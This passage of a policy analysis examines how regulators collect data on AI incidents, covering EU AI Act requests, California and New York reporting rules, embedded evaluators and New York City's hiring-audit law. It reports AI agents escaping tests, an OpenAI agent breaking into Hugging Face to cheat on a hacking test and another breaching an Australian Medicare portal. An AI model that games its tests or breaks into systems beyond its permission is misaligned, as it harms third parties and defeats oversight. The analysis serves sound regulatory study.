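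On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the office was still analysing the replies to its first requests, which it had sent eleven weeks earlier.

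By using the EU's power to demand information, the Commission has mainly learned how much it was missing. A request works well when the regulator knows roughly what to ask. If officials don't know that an incident took place, they can only ask a general question and trust the company to know and mention everything relevant.

Legal disputes can also complicate requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January, while a spokesperson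 said the Commission had so far only sent requests.

Verification is the weakest part. The newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office can legally evaluate a model itself if the information it receives is insufficient. But it was still building secure facilities for such tests in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

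### Letting outsiders in

Government institutes can also test models by agreement with developers, without any legal power. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that, in May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only public body to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly. The European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about the model without getting access, although OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its models. The EU already had an AI law, but its power to demand access had not yet taken effect.

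Developers probably give the institute access because its staff can run difficult tests that are useful to them. This is some evidence that staff can matter more than legal powers. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement at any time, and may be most inclined to when the results are embarrassing.

Such agreements can also cover models that ordinary customers can't use. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies, so an official with an ordinary subscription could not have tested it.

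A test shows how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of, but someone who works inside the company can also see situations the testers didn't think of. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers embed evaluators from outside organisations, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

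No law backs these promises. Their value depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, which logs the evaluators can open, and whether they can report their findings to a government without the company's permission. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at power plants, but it employs them, so a plant's owner can't dismiss them.

Embedded evaluators could investigate the motive behind incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Stan reported in July that OpenAI's models had broken in to cheat on the test they were taking. An evaluator with access to the agents' records could check that explanation, which matters because the motive affects what a safeguard has to prevent.

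Embedded evaluators could also check the figures that companies publish. If a company claims that 2% of its conversations concern medical advice, an evaluator could independently classify 1,000 conversations drawn at random, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. This would catch a serious error in a common category, but not in a rare one. If one conversation in a million concerns a biological weapon, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. For rare categories like this, the evaluator has to examine how the company searches for dangerous conversations and try to get some past the search.

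### Objections to collecting the data

**Trade secrets.** A competitor could learn more from details of how a company trains its models than from the number of people who use them for accounting. Some usage figures are still sensitive, especially the names of large customers. A state can keep such figures confidential, as California does with reports on internal use. IBM, which scored 95, publishes far more than its rivals and has stayed in business, although it sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose.

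**Privacy.** People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a government that collected the conversations would be tempted to use them for policing. It doesn't need to collect them, because officials could send the developer a question to run on its own logs and receive only the totals. Setting a minimum group size for these totals would further protect individuals, but it would also hide rare and dangerous requests, so officials would need a separate count of those, by type and without names.

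**Security.** A government office that holds reports on the weaknesses of every major model is an attractive target for spies. When the Commission was negotiating access to OpenAI's model, a journalist asked what safeguards it had prepared, and its spokesperson gave no specifics. California restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Leaving the data with the developer and sending inspectors there is safer still, which is another argument for embedded evaluators.

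The thresholds exempt small companies from most of these duties. If the smallest developer that counts as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, needed five people at $300,000 each to prepare its reports, the cost would be $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of its revenue. Duplication is a more reasonable complaint, since a company may have to describe the same model to California, New York and the EU in three formats. SB 53 reduces this a little by letting developers use a system card, the document many already publish with a new model, as their transparency report if it contains the required information.

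**Nobody has time to read it.** This is the strongest of the objections, because it describes what has already happened. The AI Office took on the replies of more than 30 companies with a small staff, and it had no overall view in November. Asking for more documents would make that worse, but asking for a few numbers in a fixed format would not. A quarterly form could be as short as this:

| Number | Decision it would help with |
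|---|---|
| Users and requests, by country | Turning counts of incidents into rates |
| Share of requests by industry | Choosing which industries to inspect |
| Accounts closed for misuse, by type | Warning likely targets, such as banks |
| Share of requests where the software acted without a person's approval | Deciding whether agents need their own rules |
| Computing power spent on using unreleased models internally | Choosing which developer to visit first |

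Ten developers would send 200 entries a year, counting each line of the form as one entry, and one analyst could keep track of them. The numbers would still need interpreting. A company that looks harder for misuse closes more accounts, so a regulator that treated a high number of closures as a bad sign would give companies a reason to stop looking.

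## Collecting reports of AI incidents

Quarterly figures from developers would help officials plan inspections, but they would come too late when an AI system has just injured somebody or broken into a government website. Officials then need a report on that event within days, with enough detail to act on. In 2026, the definitions in the new AI laws mattered more than the deadlines, although lawyers comparing the laws tend to start with the deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), for example, highlights New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days.

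### What counts as an incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
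- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the third outcome, recruitment software that illegally rejects women causes a serious incident even though nobody is physically hurt. The provider may need a lawyer to tell whether the software has broken the law, and lawyers in different countries may disagree. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified this as a weakness because authorities would struggle to apply the threshold consistently. If one country counts every biased rejection and another waits for a court ruling, their totals cannot meaningfully be added together.

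California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition covers four kinds of incident. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, can apply before anybody is harmed.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested this definition. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the lawyers Arnold and Llerena checked the attack against each condition of the fourth kind. OpenAI's agents may have deceived the company, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may just have used every available means without hiding anything. The condition that the test not be designed to provoke deception was arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception show "materially increased" catastrophic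 risk, because the attack injured nobody and cost little compared with the statute's threshold of $1 billion. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services agreed, saying that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. None of that summer's other escapes triggered the law either, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to replace his earlier, vetoed bill with a narrower law.

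Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition requires a company to establish that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk rose before it knows whether it must report, when reports are meant to help officials find out such things. They would instead require companies to report events that are likely to change what the government knows about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced skills in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's security.

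OpenAI made a narrower proposal in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

A wider definition of an incident produces more reports. If one agent run in a million tried to get past somebody else's access controls, a company with a billion runs would have 1,000 reports to file. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping urgent reports for the few incidents that need police or emergency services and letting companies report the rest periodically, in anonymous totals if necessary. This seems right, but somebody still has to decide which incidents are urgent, and a company often won't know in the first days.

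### Who reports, and how fast

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened, or in some cases the AI Office | Not in practice before December 2027 |
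| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, the police or another suitable authority | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | DIGIT | From 1 January 2027 |

Probably nobody has had to file a report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act yet, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for those systems. The page *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, which may be formally correct.

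Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

In the EU, the 15-day reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a likely link between the incident and its system. The provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later, so it can't delay reporting because its investigation is unfinished.

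Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident, even though the hospital or employer using the system will usually notice the problem first. According to the law firm Freshfields, the duty passes to the user if the user can't reach the provider or gets no reply within 24 hours. That helps if the provider has gone out of business, but the user must first recognise that the software caused the harm, and a doctor whose patient gets worse may blame the illness.

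Some companies already report incidents under other EU laws. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance proposes that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, report only breaches of fundamental rights to the AI authorities and report everything else under their own sector's rules. This would save companies from filing twice, but a power cut caused by an AI system would be reported to the energy regulator. Nobody would count it as an AI incident unless the regulator's form included a question about whether AI was involved.

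The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) doesn't cover incidents with general-purpose models. The Commission published it in September 2025, nearly two months after the deadline set in Article 73.

### What the report contains and who reads it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's reporting form to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's form must collect the same four things.

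Neither law requires the form to include the date the company discovered the incident. The deadlines depend on that date, so an official with only the four required answers can't tell whether a report is late. Both offices could add the date to the form themselves, because the laws set only its minimum contents.

Developers and members of the public in California file reports through a portal on the website of the state's cybersecurity centre (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). As in New York, the state office, Cal OES, must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that how the office sorts reports is one of the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risk for years. If it sorts them by the harm already done, a failed break-in will rank at the bottom,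 even though it may be the best warning of the next attempt.

California's office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't have to, and it must first "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive redacted versions. The law does not mention sharing reports with other governments, or with the company or person who was harmed.

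The Hugging Face attack may be missing from the state's first yearly report, due on 1 January 2027 according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that report lists no incidents, legislators won't know whether there were no serious incidents or whether the definition excluded them.

The EU's rules require more of the authority. Once Article 73 applies in practice, the authority will have seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures, and it must tell the Commission about every serious incident, even if it takes no action. The provider must investigate, but until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Software companies normally fix faults as soon as they find them, so some will probably be unprepared for this rule.

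### An agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. The dates that follow are in Australian time and come from documents released in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
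|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
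| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The public hears of it | 97 |

The last date comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

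No legal deadline seems to have applied to OpenAI. New York's law had not taken effect, and the incident hardly fits the definition of a reportable incident that New York shares with California. Nobody died or was hurt, OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records, and the agent got around the Australian government's controls rather than its developer's. If both states' time limits had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report to New York within 72 hours, by 15 August, and to California within 15 days, by 27 August. A report under California's law would have gone to an office there that had no duty to tell Australia.

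Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and the report goes to the EU country where the incident happened. Article 55 comes closer to covering the OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian government portal. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, a report of a "serious cybersecurity breach" would have been due by 17 August. But Services Australia rated the impact as low, which makes it hard to argue that the breach was serious, and the report would have gone to Brussels. Australia had no suitable law of its own. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that the Australian government set up a task force to look for gaps in the reporting rules, and that officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law.

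A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the longest delay. As far as the documents show, 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found by reviewing billions of test and training runs. Without a duty to monitor, a strict deadline slightly favours companies that don't carry out such reviews, because they can't miss a deadline for incidents they never discover. This is the best argument for the monitoring duty in OpenAI's proposal.

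The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for nearly 36 hours. The AI Safety Institute, which had the most relevant expertise, was among the last to hear. A published address for AI incidents, with someone on duty to monitor it, would have cost very little.

Victims don't always want publicity either. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's agreement. He may have had good reasons, since the agency was still checking its logs, but a reporting system that relies on victims to speak up would miss the incidents they keep quiet.

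### What collections of news stories can show

Governments do not yet have enough reports of AI incidents, so most counts rely on news stories. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020 and is now run by a nonprofit, collects news stories that people submit and groups those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that automatically scans news from around the world.

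These collections are useful for showing that a kind of harm has happened. A hospital considering a diagnostic tool can look up what went wrong elsewhere, and a legislator can find examples that no reporting law covers, such as fraud using a clone of a relative's voice. Compiling a collection requires no legal powers, and anyone can check the original stories.

Incident collections based on news reports can't show how often incidents happen. The number of entries rises when journalists become more interested in AI, even if the number of incidents stays the same. Journalists also miss harms that nobody sees. A news-based collection could not have included the Medicare breach until 97 days after it happened, and an applicant rejected by biased software will usually never know there was anything to report. Coverage is also better for famous companies and for countries with many technology reporters.

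The OECD has also tried to get everyone to describe incidents in the same way. It separates AI incidents, where harm has occurred, from AI hazards, where harm could plausibly have followed. By these definitions the Medicare breach was at least a hazard, and the laws in California and New York mostly ignore hazards. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, only seven of them compulsory. The items include the harm, who suffered it, and the system and its use. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission said that it wanted its own template to fit with the OECD's work.

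The framework can make reports from different countries comparable, but it can't require anyone to submit them. A country can use all 29 items and still receive no reports if it sets its legal threshold for reporting too high.

### From reports to rates

Suppose a country receives 100 incident reports in one year and 150 in the next. A newspaper could truthfully say that reports of AI incidents had risen by half. Whether AI became more dangerous depends on two other numbers, the share of incidents that people report and the amount of use:

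incidents = reports ÷ share reported

rate = incidents ÷ uses

All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 150 |
| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 750 |
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 1,000 | 250 |

The number of incidents fell by a quarter, and the incident rate fell by three quarters. Reports rose only because people reported a larger share of incidents, which is what a government wants from a new reporting portal. A minister who judged the portal by the number of reports might conclude that it had failed.

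The result depends heavily on the share of incidents reported, which is the number officials are least likely to know. If that share had stayed at 10%, there would have been 1,500 incidents in the second year, or 500 per million. If it had dropped to 5%, the rate would have stayed at 1,000 per million. The 150 reports are therefore consistent with either a halving of the rate or no change.

An authority can estimate the share of AI incidents that companies report by checking how many of the incidents covered in the press they had also reported. The estimate will probably be too high, because a company is more likely to report an incident that a journalist is already asking about. Checking the logs of a few randomly chosen systems would be more accurate but cost much more. Officials can also track deaths separately, since people rarely hide a death, although they may not connect it with AI.

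The number of uses is also a crude measure, because one use may be a question about a recipe or ten hours of work by an agent with access to a company's servers. If people ask many more questions about recipes, the rate of incidents per use falls without anything becoming safer. Counting agents separately and measuring their use in hours of work would help.

An official who wants to know whether a safeguard works should look at the rate, but a hospital preparing for patients should look at the total. In the example where the share stays at 10%, the rate halves while the number of people affected rises by 50%.

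### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain some weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, then set up a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has since received more than two million.

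Several features make this work. NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details from the reports. Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, because the FAA agrees not to fine them or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Experienced pilots and air traffic controllers read the reports and warn the people who can fix a confusing chart or a badly placed switch. Accidents go through a separate, compulsory system with its own investigators, so the confidential one can concentrate on near misses.

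Few of these conditions hold for AI. An anonymous report from a pilot could come from almost any of thousands of people. But only a few companies train the largest models, so a report that an unreleased model broke into a government website would identify the company, and perhaps the team. The FAA's promise also has no close equivalent in AI, because an engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose. She is more likely to fear her employer, which controls her salary and her shares.

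SB 53 deals with part of this fear by forbidding retaliation against employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update the reporting employee monthly on what the company has done. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by a high standard, "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway.

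But the Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something odd has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside organisations that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. This matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Near misses, which provide most of the value of incident reporting in aviation, will often fall short of a "substantial danger".

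Companies have reasons not to report incidents. After OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information about theirs, the AI Office asked them more questions. It was right to ask, but a competitor that had reported nothing may have concluded that reporting leads to more scrutiny. The regulator can reduce this effect by asking every large developer the same questions after an incident, including those that say they had none.

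Governments could copy more of the aviation system for reporting incidents. A body that tests models but can't fine anyone, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could collect confidential reports the way NASA does. It could publish the general lesson, for example that agents had found a way out of a common kind of test environment, and wait a few months before releasing details that would identify a company. Legislators could also promise not to fine a developer for an accidental breach that it reports quickly and fixes. The promise would have to exclude breaches that cause serious harm, or companies would take more risks because they expected to avoid a fine.

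A good AI incident report could contain far more evidence than a pilot's report, because developers have minute-by-minute logs of what an agent did, while pilots report from memory.

Confidential reports still wouldn't show how often AI incidents happen. NASA warns against using its totals to estimate how often something happens, because the reports are voluntary. Aviation officials can calculate accident rates because they have compulsory accident reports and a good count of flights.

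### One form

A developer that has an incident in 2027 may have to describe it to California, New York, Illinois, the EU and anyone it harmed. Each legislature will probably keep its own deadline and definition, but they could all accept the same form. The two American forms already match. The table adds questions raised by the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, several of which come from Arnold and Llerena.

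| Question | Required in California and New York? | What officials could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Yes | Find related incidents |
| When and how did the company discover it? | No | Check the deadline and the company's monitoring |
| Did it involve internal use of a model? | Yes | Watch models the public can't use |
| Which safeguards were switched off or failed? | No | Warn other developers |
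| Who was affected, and has the company told them? | No | Pass on the warning |
| Is any harm continuing? | No | Decide how urgent it is |
| How much similar use took place without an incident? | No | Work out a rate |

A company could answer most of these in a one-page first report, mark the rest as unknown, and fill them in later. It should be able to say "unknown" without penalty at first, because otherwise it will wait until it has the answers. Some developers will never have them all. The New York governor's memorandum on the RAISE Act, which DWT quotes, lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when somebody else has modified the model.

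Collecting incident reports about AI in ordinary products may not require a new form. Hospitals, banks and power companies already report accidents and failures to their own regulators. Adding one question to those forms, about whether software that learns from data played a part, would reveal incidents that AI companies never hear about. Some people would answer it wrongly, but the regulator could call them to check.

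## Checking compliance and acting on breaches

A company that files no incident reports may have had no incidents, or it may be ignoring the law, and officials can find out which only by checking. Most AI laws are too new to show how well such checks work. An exception is New York City's Local Law 144, for which enforcement began in July 2023. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and tell candidates that the tool is being used. Researchers and state auditors have since examined the employers, the audits and the city agency in charge.

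Hiring tools are only partly comparable to powerful AI models. Any employer in the city might use hiring software, but so few companies train frontier models that an authority could check all of them every year. Bias in hiring is also easier to measure than the danger of a model. They are more alike in the decisions that lawmakers leave to companies. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, much as OpenAI could decide whether the attack on Hugging Face was a reportable incident. Employers also choose and pay the auditors of their tools, and AI developers may end up doing the same.

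### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students looked for the required audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would. They had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, which turned up two more audits. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

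The count probably misses some documents because the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and shops or warehouses may behave differently. Still, an audit is not much use to job seekers if a trained student can't find it in half an hour.

Of the 391 employers, 267 had open jobs in New York City, and 14 of those (5%) had published an audit. The compliance rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many of the 267 had to publish one. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

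Suppose two employers use the same software to score CVs. One interviews only the applicants with the highest scores, and the other gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's rating. The law covers only the first employer. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a breach or a sign that the law doesn't apply. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may:

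- use no such tool;
- use one but not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool isn't covered;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and keep it private to avoid trouble;
- notify candidates by email or post;
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer with no tool has done nothing wrong, while one that keeps its audit private has broken the law, and from outside they look the same. The compliance rate therefore depends on a number that nobody has:

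| Share of the 267 employers using a covered tool (assumed) | Employers that should publish | Compliance rate if 14 do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 100% |
| 20% | 53 | 26% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |
| 100% | 267 | 5% |

Even these rates are accurate only if all 14 had to publish, and some may have done so out of caution. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

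Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which shows how much employers' own judgement matters. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed that company's conduct without producing any documents, so anyone counting published audits would class it as a failure.

A legislature could remove most of the ambiguity by making every employer above a certain size state whether it uses such software and, if it thinks its tool is exempt, why. Failing to do so would then be a breach, and officials could check the stated reasons. US federal agencies already have to say publicly when they use no AI. New York State could ask AI companies near the RAISE Act's thresholds for a similar statement, since a company's absence from its list of registered developers will be just as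 ambiguous.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had an audit. An industry report found that over 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to process job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

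The two studies' findings on how fair the tools are may be quite close, although they seem to disagree. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Each audit contains many ratios, because it covers each sex, each ethnic group and their combinations. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they fall at random, the chance that a report with 30 ratios has at least one low ratio is 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%.

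Both figures describe only the audits that employers chose to publish. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it. One employer took down an audit with two low ratios before the Cornell students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't answer the researchers' question.

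Missing data makes the published ratios less informative still. In 83% of audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range within which a group's true selection rate must lie:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Suppose that 50% of men pass, 40 of 100 women pass, and there are 100 applicants of unknown sex. The published ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.8. If all the unknown applicants were women, the women's pass rate could be from 20% (if none of them passed) to 70% (if all of them did), and the ratio from 0.4 to 1.4. On the extreme assumption that all unknown applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could examine might actually be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the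 same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

A published audit may also reveal little about the employer that posted it. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and applicants often can't tell how much of it came from the employer they are applying to. About 16% of reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and some auditors had produced the test scores with a random number generator. For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. But the employer may interview only the top tenth, where the gap between groups can be large even if they score above the median at equal rates.

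The researchers could find 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law forbids using a tool whose audit is more than a year old. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers therefore recommend requiring employers to file a compliant audit in a public register before using a tool. The register would keep old versions. They found no sign that the city had taken action against anyone.

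### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published Audit Report 2024-N-6 on the enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The audit covered the law's first two years, to June 2025, and found the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

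An IT company's blog post (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*) reports that the department had received two complaints in that time. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's information line, and only three reached the department. In one case, 311 told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

Lost calls can't fully explain why there were so few complaints. If 311 loses three of every four complaints, and all complaints come by phone, about eight would have arrived in two years had none been lost. The loss rate comes from only 12 test calls, so the number could be anywhere from about four to 36, but even 36 is very few for a citywide law. Most applicants who might have complained probably never learned that software had scored them.

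The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential breaches, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company can have several breaches, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved, but the difference suggests that the department's reviewers missed nearly all of them. The reviewers had not used the department's "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

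Six months before the audit came out, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. But the department left the technology office's help largely unused, so extra experts might have made little difference unless somebody had also made the law a priority.

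*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the city's reply. Both work for DCI, which carries out bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in the 2025 study, so DCI gains when employers worry about enforcement. According to them, the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, proper tracking, technical advice and better reviews. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential breaches the audit had identified. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited.

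The department accepted the recommendations that would improve its handling of complaints but refused those that would test whether relying on complaints was enough. It has little evidence for its view that breaches aren't widespread. It chose the 32 companies for the review from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the review could not have found any that hadn't published one.

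The department has changed a good deal since. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the national regulator. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases. In October the department proposed a rule to stop companies escaping liability under consumer law by blaming their technology. The largest case WilmerHale describes, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned pay for delivery workers. It shows that the department can now take on a large technology company, but not that anyone is checking bias audits.

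### Waiting for complaints or looking for breaches

Under complaint-led enforcement, an authority acts when somebody reports a problem. This costs little, leaves most law-abiding companies alone, and works well when victims know what happened to them, as when a customer's refund never arrives. Under proactive enforcement, the authority chooses whom to inspect, which costs more but can find breaches that victims can't see.

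Local Law 144 needs proactive enforcement, but it is unclear how far the department can go. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the city no powers to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement. Both could be partly right, because officials can read an employer's website without special powers but might need them to demand records showing how the employer uses a score. WilmerHale says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it is describing the city's consumer protection law, so this power may not extend to Local Law 144.

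The city could look for breaches without searching thousands of websites. The 2025 study identified 22 companies that sell hiring tools and 11 that audit them, and the city could ask all 33 which of their clients hire in New York. Comparing the answers with the audits those clients have published would show who had bought an audit without publishing it. Some companies would refuse, since the law puts no duties on sellers or auditors, but even a few answers would be more useful than the two complaints made in two years.

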